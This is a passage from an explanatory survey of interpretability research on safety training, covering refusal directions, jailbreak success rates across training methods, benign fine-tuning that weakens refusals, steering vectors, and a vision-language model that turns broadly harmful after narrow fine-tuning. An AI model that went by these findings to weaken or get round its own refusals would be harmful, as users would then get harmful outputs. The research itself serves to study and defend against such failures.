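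Training a model to be safer may also leave its weights almost unchanged. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined a GPT-2 model that had become less toxic after training on pairs of preferred and rejected text. The vectors in the weights that promote toxic words were still there, and each part of the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the same part of the original.

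Training can also affect later tokens in an answer, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log probability of each token in an unsafe answer. For tokens 20 to 100, a staged training method lowered it by 9.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for the baseline.

Results also vary with the kind of training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse: example answers, examples that included written reasoning, and pairs of better and worse answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks from one large test set succeeded 47.8% of the time after training on example answers, 45.3% after training with reasoning, and 21.8% after training on pairs. In all three models, training with reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods.

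The trained models also responded differently to steering. Adding the refusal direction at a strength of 10 cut every Llama version's accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions from around 30% to 4% or less, while the Gemma versions' accuracy stayed stable. No training method produced refusals that were at once spread across many parts of the network, responsive to small corrections and harmless to general ability.

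Training can also make a model refuse less without removing its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted simple classifiers to the activations of eight safety-trained models, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions they had fine-tuned on harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

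The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer began. There, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. This pattern fits a break in the link between recognising harm and refusing, although a classifier can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Steering towards refusal might restore that link, but the study didn't test this.

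If training often redirects abilities that a model already has, a steering vector might produce much of the same improvement. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six image generators improved with reinforcement learning. The researchers added vectors to the original models, using the same vectors for every prompt, and trained only those vectors to imitate the improved versions. This recovered 90% to 96% of the improvement in measures such as image quality and the accuracy of displayed text.

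In one generator, the vectors and the reinforcement learning also worked through the same route, changing what information the image part of the network took from the text part. When the researchers blocked that route, most of the gains from both methods disappeared.

Averaging the difference between the activations of the improved and original models produced much worse vectors, which recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain. A difference in means may therefore fall well short of what a trained vector could achieve. None of these measurements concerned safety, but language models show a similar pattern in mathematics. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained vectors alone matched models whose weights were all trained with reinforcement learning. However, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) argues that training vectors and training weights can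 each produce changes that the other can't, and that using both together works better than either alone.

Direct comparisons on unsafe behaviour are rarer. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated image questions too. A judge scored the worst of three answers to each question, and the average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. Fine-tuning the model again on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score to 40.8. Steering by subtracting the average difference between the harmful and original models' activations lowered it to 50.4 at best, and the same strength at another layer lowered it only to 69.1.

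Fine-tuning worked better in this case, but both remedies left the model far more harmful than it had been at the start. The steering vector also required access to the original model, and a developer who still had that model could use it instead.
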